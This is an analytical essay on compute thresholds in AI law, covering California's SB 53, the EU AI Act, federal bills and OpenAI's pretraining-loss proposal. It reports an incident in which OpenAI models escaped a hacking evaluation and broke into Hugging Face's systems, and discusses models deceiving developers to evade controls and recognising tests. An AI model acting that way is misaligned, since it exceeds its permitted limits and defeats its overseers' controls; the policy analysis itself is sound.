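SB 53 also began with a faster way to change its scope. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a July version that let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, without a new vote. Legislators removed this power before the final vote. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53*, lists the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10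 million to $1 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. This exclusion matters more now than it did then, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the compute threshold.

In place of the Attorney General's power, the enacted law requires the state's Department of Technology to make annual recommendations to the legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must say whether and how to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer so that they apply to models and companies at the frontier of AI development.

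The law also sets out what the department must consider. A developer should be able to find out as early as possible whether it is covered, ideally before training starts. The test should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to verify the answer. The department must take account of similar thresholds elsewhere and align with a federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

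Training compute is simple and gives early warning, so these criteria favour keeping it. Most measures that would reflect a breakthrough need a finished model, so the criteria offer less support for a department that wants to switch to one. The instruction to cover the actual frontier favours switching, and the law does not specify which consideration takes priority.

### How long a change would take

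The Institute for Law & AI warned in a 2025 commentary that better algorithms and distillation could leave dangerous models below a fixed threshold, and that mechanisms for updating the threshold would probably drop out of California's bills unless somebody championed them. SB 53 kept such a mechanism, but it gives no official the power to change anything. California officials also lack the European Commission's power to add individual dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

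Suppose a laboratory finds a tenfold efficiency gain in February 2027, just after the first recommendations. The next set is due by 1 January 2028. If the legislature waits for it, passes a bill during 2028 and follows the usual calendar, the new definition takes effect in January 2029, 23 months after the breakthrough. By then, ordinary progress of threefold a year would have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a further factor of eight, or about 80 if progress were tenfold a year.

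The legislature can act without waiting for the department. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, 11 months after the imagined discovery. Wiblin describes two faster routes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. An urgency measure takes effect the day the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. The governor can also call a special session, where a bill needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Moses adds the budget, executive orders and emergency powers as possible shortcuts.

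Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so an urgency vote is realistic, but legislators would still have to know that a breakthrough had happened. Under the Attorney General's version, officials would have found it just as hard to learn of a breakthrough and would have had to consult the public on a new rule, but they would not have needed a legislative majority. That version also applied only to the definition of a large developer, and the Attorney General might still have had to argue about whether changing that definition included changing the compute threshold.

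### The Hugging Face incident

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state.

Accounts differ on why the incident fell outside the rules. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that the cause was relying on the 10^26 threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. KQED's explanation is that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and exempts safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running.

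The law's wording supports both explanations, because an incident must meet two conditions before anyone has to report it. First, it must involve a frontier model. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but it keeps its training compute secret, so the public cannot check whether either was above 10^26 FLOP. If both were below, the law did not require a report.

Second, the incident must fit one of four definitions. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported anything on that scale from Hugging Face. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

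That exception is narrower than KQED suggests. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but the models were not supposed to leave the test environment. A lawyer could argue that the test had not been designed to elicit the escape, but would also have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A company that must decide this for itself within 15 days might easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

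A lower compute threshold would not have been enough to bring the incident under the law. California would also have needed a broader definition of an incident, and if the models were above 10^26 FLOP, that change alone would have been enough. McCandlish is right that the threshold can exclude such cases, but this incident is poor evidence for lowering it.

In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta took a different approach and sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for attacks its agents carried out. Such a lawsuit can punish a company for an attack that someone else has already noticed. If companies also had to report attacks and near misses, officials would learn about those that no victim has made public.

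### The November 2026 report

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

Several proposals would restore provisions that legislators removed a year earlier. The state would license independent evaluators and have them examine every covered company. Whistleblower protection would again cover contractors and would now also cover former employees. The state would also set minimum safety standards, where each company now sets its own. In an emergency, it could order the immediate shutdown of a model if the developer refused to act. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous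 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the normal deadline for reporting incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

For the Hugging Face incident, the important change is that companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would remove the injury requirement, which the incident most clearly failed to meet. The limit on which models the duty covers would remain unless the state changed that too.

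Descriptions of the report's scope differ. The governor's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises baseline standards for "all AI companies". Wiblin describes the standards as binding on every large frontier company. The first description would cover a small firm with a much better algorithm, but the second probably would not. The Department of Technology also remains responsible for reviewing the compute threshold, and its first recommendations are due six weeks after the report.

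Two of the November proposals address sudden progress in another way. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. By Wiblin's account, evaluators could also speak to any employees and see any records their work required, and would give the state their unredacted findings. State officials could then read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and would learn of a breakthrough at a covered company before its competitors did.

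The cap could be easy to evade, and Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research in a way that stops companies from relabelling it. The cap also may not survive, since Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed the standards, the verification, the incident reports and the shutdown power but did not mention the cap. All of these measures need legislation, and the legislature returns on 7 December 2026.

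### A line at 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and now says it regarded the bill's 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish accepts that this may burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic cannot see competitors' training data, but it believes its own methods are more efficient, so more of its models probably fall between the two thresholds.

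The proposal would fix the most obvious fault in the present law. Nesov guesses that the larger Claude models released early in 2026 were trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the current threshold of 10^26 but well above the proposed 10^25. Ordinary algorithmic progress would cancel out the tenfold reduction in one to two years, and a breakthrough could do so at once. McCandlish seems to accept this too, and says that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

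In October a federal bill drafted by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, replied on X that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he warned that, as written, "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

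Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of that size costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise.

But 306 models would still leave out most of Silicon Valley, and they will come from fewer companies than that, because the big developers release several models a year. Most start-ups use or fine-tune models that others have trained. California's definition of a frontier developer excludes them because they have not used the necessary compute themselves. A federal law with a looser definition could include them, so Sacks's allies have good reason to examine that clause.

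The effect on start-ups that do train large models depends on the revenue test. If Congress adopted Anthropic's proposal as McCandlish describes it, the 10^25 line would apply only to large developers, and a start-up would have no new duties until it became one. If California lowered its own line to 10^25 for all developers and kept the $500 million test, the start-up would have to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents, be truthful about catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. These duties would be a real burden for a company with 20 employees, but not a ruinous one. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a bill that gives every developer above 10^25 FLOP the full set of duties, including outside evaluation.

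### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois now have laws similar to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and Singer and colleagues trace both to California's example. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws share the same main elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The details vary, however. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Like SB 53, the New York law places duties only on model developers, and CSIS notes that American bills often set a high training threshold.

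Similar state laws are easier for companies to follow, but one breakthrough can make several of them ineffective at once. Congress could extend this weakness to the whole country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading AI developer's plan to write the three states' approach into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules. If the federal law copied California's 10^26 threshold, the state could no longer lower it.

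The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would also permanently override state laws. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz calls it at its core a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with a new power to shut models down in an emergency. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with both very large revenues and very large AI spending. An early analysis that Mowshowitz cites found that the regulator could move these thresholds, which critics saw as a danger to open-weight models. Letting the regulator move them is a faster way to respond than sending a yearly report to a legislature.

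### Regulating the company instead

The idea of choosing companies by their size is older. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed rules for companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute (Ball has since joined OpenAI). They argue that rules aimed at one model overlook many risks that come from what a developer does as a whole, such as how it handles new algorithmic secrets and the danger that an insider sabotages its internal safety systems.

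This approach works well if the breakthrough happens at a large company. Anthropic would remain covered if it cut its training runs to a hundredth of their present size, because its spending would still be very large. Inspectors could also ask who knows about a new method and how the company protects it. Under a compute threshold, those questions don't arise until someone uses the method in a large enough training run.

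Spending is a better trigger than revenue. A laboratory can spend billions of its investors' money before it sells anything, and SB 53 would then treat it as a small company. Both figures are available before training starts, and auditors already check them. A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by moving research into a separate firm or booking it as something else. California's rule that revenue includes affiliates addresses the first method, and a spending rule would need the same provision.

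The difficulty arises when a small firm makes the discovery. Suppose again that a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and that a firm with $20 million in revenue finds a method ten times as efficient. The table compares this firm with other developers under three rules: SB 53 as it stands, SB 53 with an additional threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, and a rule for companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on research, a figure chosen only for illustration. The other developers all use the old method.

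| Developer | Training FLOP | SB 53 now | Extra line at 10^25 | Company rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, largest run | 3 × 10^26 | Full duties | Full duties | Covered |
| Large company, smaller run | 5 × 10^25 | No duties for this model | Full duties | Covered |
| Rich laboratory without sales | 3 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| Small firm with the new method | 2 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

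Both proposed reforms would cover the large company's smaller model, which lacks the dangerous ability, and leave out the small firm's model, which has it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the small firm's final run costs about $14 million, so any spending threshold high enough to spare ordinary start-ups would miss it. The revenue test that protects start-ups from the burden Sacks describes would also exempt this firm.

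Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for everyone, with small firms subject only to the basic duties, would cover this model. If the new method were a hundred times as efficient, the run would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP and again fall below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that run would have applied to DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and would cover many models with no dangerous abilities.

It is unclear how likely such a firm is. A small team can find an important method, but turning it into a dangerous model is harder, especially if the method's full benefit appears only in large runs. A spending test might well have covered DeepSeek, if the reports about its chips were right. A firm that announced a tenfold gain would also attract investors quickly and might cross the spending threshold within a year, although by then it could have published the model's parameters.

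California's legislators wrote in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

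## The European Union's threshold and the power to override it

The European Commission has two powers that California's officials lack. It can impose the AI Act's extra duties on a single general-purpose model below the compute threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have used either power.

### What the threshold presumes

The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, attaches the extra duties to models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

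The European Commission expects the level of ability required by that standard to change as models improve, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Suppose one of the best models of 2026 can break into well-defended computer systems. A model released in 2029 with the same ability might be far behind the leaders and no longer meet the definition, even if nobody had improved the defences.

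A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission of its model. It should submit benchmark scores or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to keep complying with the extra duties while the Commission decides. It can't rebut the presumption by citing its safety measures, because the Commission holds that safeguards don't remove a model's underlying risk. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider.

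This procedure makes it less risky to lower the threshold after a breakthrough. If the lower threshold covers a weaker model made with an older method, its developer can have the model exempted by showing that it does badly on tests. A start-up would still have to prepare the case, but a threshold set too low would do less lasting damage than in California, which has no such procedure.

### How the Commission counts

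The 2025 guidelines settle several cases that the Act's broad rule on counting compute left open:

| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | No |
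| Training a larger model that the developer then distils | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

Leaving out safety tests is sensible, since a developer near the threshold then has no reason to skimp on them to stay below it. The guidelines also exclude research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", so the experiments behind a new method add nothing to the total, and a tenfold breakthrough lowers the count by the full factor of ten. It is unclear how this exclusion applies when AI agents do the research and learn the lessons.

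An estimate may be off by 30%, so a provider who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25. This error is small compared with the efficiency gains that threaten the threshold.

The guidelines also cover continued training, the practice that makes Anthropic's 2026 figures hard to interpret. The Commission considers a model to be the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pretraining run. If a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, sells it for a year and then trains it further with 3 × 10^24, the combined compute crosses the threshold and the company has to notify the Commission.

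According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into a strong reasoning model with about 5% of V3's training compute. Another company could have done the same with V3's published parameters and stayed well below the threshold.

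Legal scholars have proposed ways to close gaps in how compute is counted. Better counting would make the totals more comparable, but they would still not reflect an algorithmic breakthrough.

### A dangerous model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a start-up finds a much more efficient training method and uses it to train a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is as good as the leading models at finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended computer systems, and the start-up plans to sell access to it in Europe.

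The start-up estimates its training compute before the run, as the Commission expects, and finds it is half the threshold, so it has no duty to notify anyone. Because the model is above 10^23 FLOP, the start-up still has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider. These include keeping technical documentation on the model's training, tests and compute, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask to see. If the start-up publishes the parameters under a free licence and makes no money from the model, it is exempt from keeping that documentation.

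After training, the start-up tests the model and learns what it can do. The Act, read literally, may then require the start-up to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a provider two weeks to do so once a model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But the 2025 guidelines interpret this duty narrowly, so that only compute triggers a notification until the Commission adds other criteria. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them, but a start-up's lawyers would probably rely on them.

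Somebody else then has to notice the model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Neither the Commission nor the panel can test a model it has not heard of, so the first warning would probably come from customers, outside researchers or the victims of an attack.

The AI Office has so far concentrated its safety work on companies it already knows. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The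 safety requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release.

In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI similarly recommended that regulators watch the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. This is good advice for an office with limited staff, but it makes an unknown start-up even less likely to attract attention.

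Once the AI Office knows about the model, it needs evidence that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
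- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Most of the criteria on this list weigh against designating the start-up's model, which is small and cheap to train and has few users. The case for designation would rest almost entirely on evaluations, and the Commission warned in 2025 that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods.

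The start-up could also argue that its model matches the leaders at hacking but is mediocre at everything else. The Act does not specify whether one frontier-level ability is enough. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. That flexibility would help the Commission act in an unforeseen case, though the start-up could use the uncertainty to challenge the Commission in court.

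The table compares the start-up's position with that of a company that trains an equally capable model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

| | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission learns of the model | From the provider, possibly before training starts | From somebody else, probably after release |
| Who has to prove their case | The provider | The Commission |
| The provider has to comply | From the moment the model meets the threshold | Once the Commission informs it of the designation |
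| The provider can contest the decision | With its notification | After six months, with new reasons |

The Commission has no fixed deadline for designating a model. If outside testers took a month to discover the ability, the panel another month to write its alert, and the Commission three months to obtain documents, test the model and hear the start-up, the extra duties would begin five months after release. Those durations are guesses, and a public emergency might shorten them. Even a fast decision could come too late for a model with published parameters, because people could already have downloaded them.

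A designation also covers only one model. If the training method leaked and ten other firms used it, the Commission would have to find and designate ten more models.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission could instead lower the threshold for everyone through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain details of a law on its own. Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

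Parliament and the member states' governments can still block a delegated act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that each has three months to object and can extend this by another three. If a laboratory found a tenfold efficiency gain in February 2027, and the Commission heard of it at once and took three months to draft a lower threshold, the change could take effect in August, or in November if either institution extended its deadline. California would need 11 to 23 months through ordinary legislation.

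Drafting may take longer than three months. In February 2026, an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the Digital Omnibus came into force in late July, and it appears not to have changed by early December.

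A review might not lower the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models. As more companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, both that aim and the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities favour a higher threshold.

Article 51 also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. This could be a better way to cover the start-up's model than lowering the compute threshold. If the Commission presumed that any model above a certain test score had high-impact capabilities, the start-up would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of getting that score, whether it had trained the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP or a tenth as much. It is hard to choose a test that tracks danger and that developers can't easily manipulate.

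The Commission has been slow to take this route. The same internal note lists work on the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which is outside research published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines one alternative. Reach is a useful criterion for harms that grow with the number of users, such as biased answers or mass manipulation, but it would miss a hacking model with twenty customers.

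### What a first filter can do

The European system largely follows the design that Heim and Koessler defended in 2024. In their view, a compute threshold should show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on understanding those models. Tests and risk assessments should then determine which safety measures a model needs. A rule can require precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

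Hooker argued the same year that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism lacked nuance about what thresholds are for.

Defenders of compute thresholds are right about models above the threshold, since later tests can clear a harmless one. Hooker's argument that compute is a poor proxy for risk would be a much stronger objection if crossing 10^25 FLOP meant that a company could not sell its model.

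Hooker has the better argument about models below the threshold, because the threshold triggers no tests for them. Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little training compute could be dangerous, but answer that other laws partly cover them. Laws against hacking, for example, apply whatever model the attacker used. But they punish the attacker afterwards and don't require the developer to test a model before publishing it.

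A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of dangerous models that are above the threshold, t the share of those that the tests identify, and d the share of the models below the threshold that officials discover in some other way, such as through an alert from the scientific panel. The share of dangerous models that the system finds is then

s × t + (1 − s) × d

Suppose, using invented figures, that s and t are both 90% and d is 20%, so the system finds 83% of the dangerous models. If a breakthrough then lets most developers build such models with less compute, and s drops to 30%, the system finds only 41%. Perfect tests would raise this to 44%, while raising d to 60% instead would raise it to 69%. After a breakthrough, a regulator therefore gains much more from finding the models it doesn't yet see than from better tests of those it does.

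Heim and Koessler knew that other measures track risk more closely. They suggested combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. They rejected both as first filters because a regulator needs a number that is cheap to obtain and available early. Anthropic's 2026 figures weaken that argument, since an early number is of little use if it is a poor measure of risk.

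### Thresholds that move by themselves

The law could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for officials to act. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold could fall by a factor of three every January. The table starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The last three columns show how much compute the ability takes if efficiency improves threefold a year, tenfold a year, or threefold a year with a further tenfold breakthrough during 2027.

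| January | Threshold | Threefold growth | Tenfold growth | Threefold growth and a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^23 |

The schedule works if the pace it assumes is correct. If the true pace is tenfold, the rule no longer covers the ability within a year, and the gap keeps growing. After the breakthrough, the threshold is five times too high and stays that way, because a schedule set in advance doesn't adjust for unforeseen events.

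A falling threshold also quickly becomes a burden. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP costs less than $1 million. By 2029 the rule would cover many university projects and small companies. Most of their models would be harmless, so regulators would need a simple way to exempt those developers.

A threshold could also be relative, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning expected only 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run. A regulator with a small staff could examine that many properly. The Commission is also well placed to run such a rule, because providers of models above 10^25 FLOP have to report their compute to two significant figures.

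However, this kind of threshold usually moves in the wrong direction for an ability whose compute needs are falling. If the largest run grows from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, even as better methods reduce the compute that the ability requires. The threshold would fall only if the leading developers began to use smaller runs and the law based it on the largest run of the past year, not the largest ever. A single company that continued to train very large models would keep it high for everyone.

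A threshold that follows the leading developers suits a government worried mainly about new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest training runs. If the worry is that a known ability will spread to more people, a falling threshold is a better fit. Neither design would have covered the start-up with the new method in its first year.

### Lower thresholds for special fields

President Biden's 2023 order, in force until January 2025, also set a threshold for biology. Developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Such models are usually much smaller than language models, and a model that helps design a dangerous virus may have no other useful capabilities. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to update these technical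 conditions regularly.

A field-specific threshold makes sense where models can become dangerous with unusually little compute. It puts a heavy duty on a small group of developers without burdening ordinary start-ups. But its effect depends on how the law defines the field. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and spends 5% of that on biological sequences. That is 4 × 10^24 FLOP of biological training, 40 times the American order's threshold for biological models. The order still would not have covered the model, because it was not mainly biological and used less than 10^26 FLOP overall.

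The EU's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models. The 2025 guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as forecasting the weather or playing chess, even if they were trained with 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, the rules would not cover a model that could only design proteins. The Commission could not designate such a model, however dangerous it was, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. A European threshold for biology would therefore probably need new legislation.

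Algorithmic breakthroughs can happen in biology too, and a threshold that is already low can't be lowered much further. At the speed in the Commission's H100 example, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes 64 chips about 37 days, which a well-funded university laboratory could manage. If efficiency improved tenfold, a single server with eight chips could do the equivalent in a month.

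## Pretraining loss as a shared limit: OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing limits instead on a result of training, pretraining loss, which is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text that was not in its training data. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning and developers can easily make it look worse than it is.

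### What loss measures

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To find the loss at that position, the developer takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really does come next, and changes the sign. For a text of n tokens, the average is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token it had to predict, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on.

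Suppose a text starts with "Water" and continues with "boils at 100 degrees". A model might give "boils" a probability of 0.2, "at" 0.7, "100" 0.5 and "degrees" 0.9. The four losses are 1.61, 0.36, 0.69 and 0.11, and their average is 0.69. A better model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95 would have an average loss of 0.50. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss, so the first model's perplexity is 2.0. On average, that model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the same as loss.

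Loss depends on how good a model's predictions are, regardless of how many operations its training took. Suppose a new method is ten times as efficient as an old one, and a model is trained with each using the same number of operations. A compute threshold would treat the two models alike, but a loss limit could separate them because the old-method model is weaker and has a higher loss. The formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla implies that the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, so the weaker model's avoidable loss would be about 1.4 times as high.

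A hobby competition shows the same effect on a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time needed to reach that loss from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Some of the steps made better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations, so operations fell by less than 33-fold.

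### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI currently measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. In OpenAI's essay, Pachocki reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and described the abilities that appeared along the way. The table converts each loss, L, to a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−L), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

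| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki considers progress on this number the main source of new abilities, even though the differences look small. In his view, pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them.

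That is his main reason for preferring loss to ordinary tests. GPT-2 would fail almost every modern test, and GPT-4 got nearly perfect scores on the tests used for GPT-3, so no test stays informative for long. Researchers can compare the losses of weak and strong models on the same text. They can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and the measure works whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

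Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on a concrete milestone they must reach before crossing it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. By the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 window, developers would also have agreed on how to evaluate such models and let others challenge their safety arguments. Later limits would follow the same pattern.

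PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. The first limit is the number that would matter most.

### The weaknesses he conceded

Pachocki himself listed several problems with using pretraining loss as a limit. Companies train and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Nobody cares about predicting text for its own sake. Loss also leaves out advances made after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

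The last problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect model could not predict every token, because the writer often had several reasonable choices. As models approach this minimum, loss falls more slowly, and each small improvement represents a larger gain in ability.

This makes it hard to say how far away a limit is. With the C^(−0.15) relationship, going from a loss of 0.73 to 0.70 takes about six times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.60, but less than twice as much if the floor is 0.30. That exponent comes from ordinary text and might be different for OpenAI's code. A regulator therefore can't tell from the number alone whether a limit of 0.70 is one good idea away or several years of work away.

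Pachocki admits in a footnote that the choice of test text matters too. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on so little code that their loss on code would be a poor measure of their general abilities. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS say that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts human writing well also predicts the mistakes people make.

### The acceleration of 2026

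*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws predict that the decline will slow, because each further reduction requires multiplying compute by a larger factor.

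OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. But it didn't publish how much compute each model used, so outsiders can't tell how much came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. A regulator checking for an algorithmic breakthrough would also need the compute figures.

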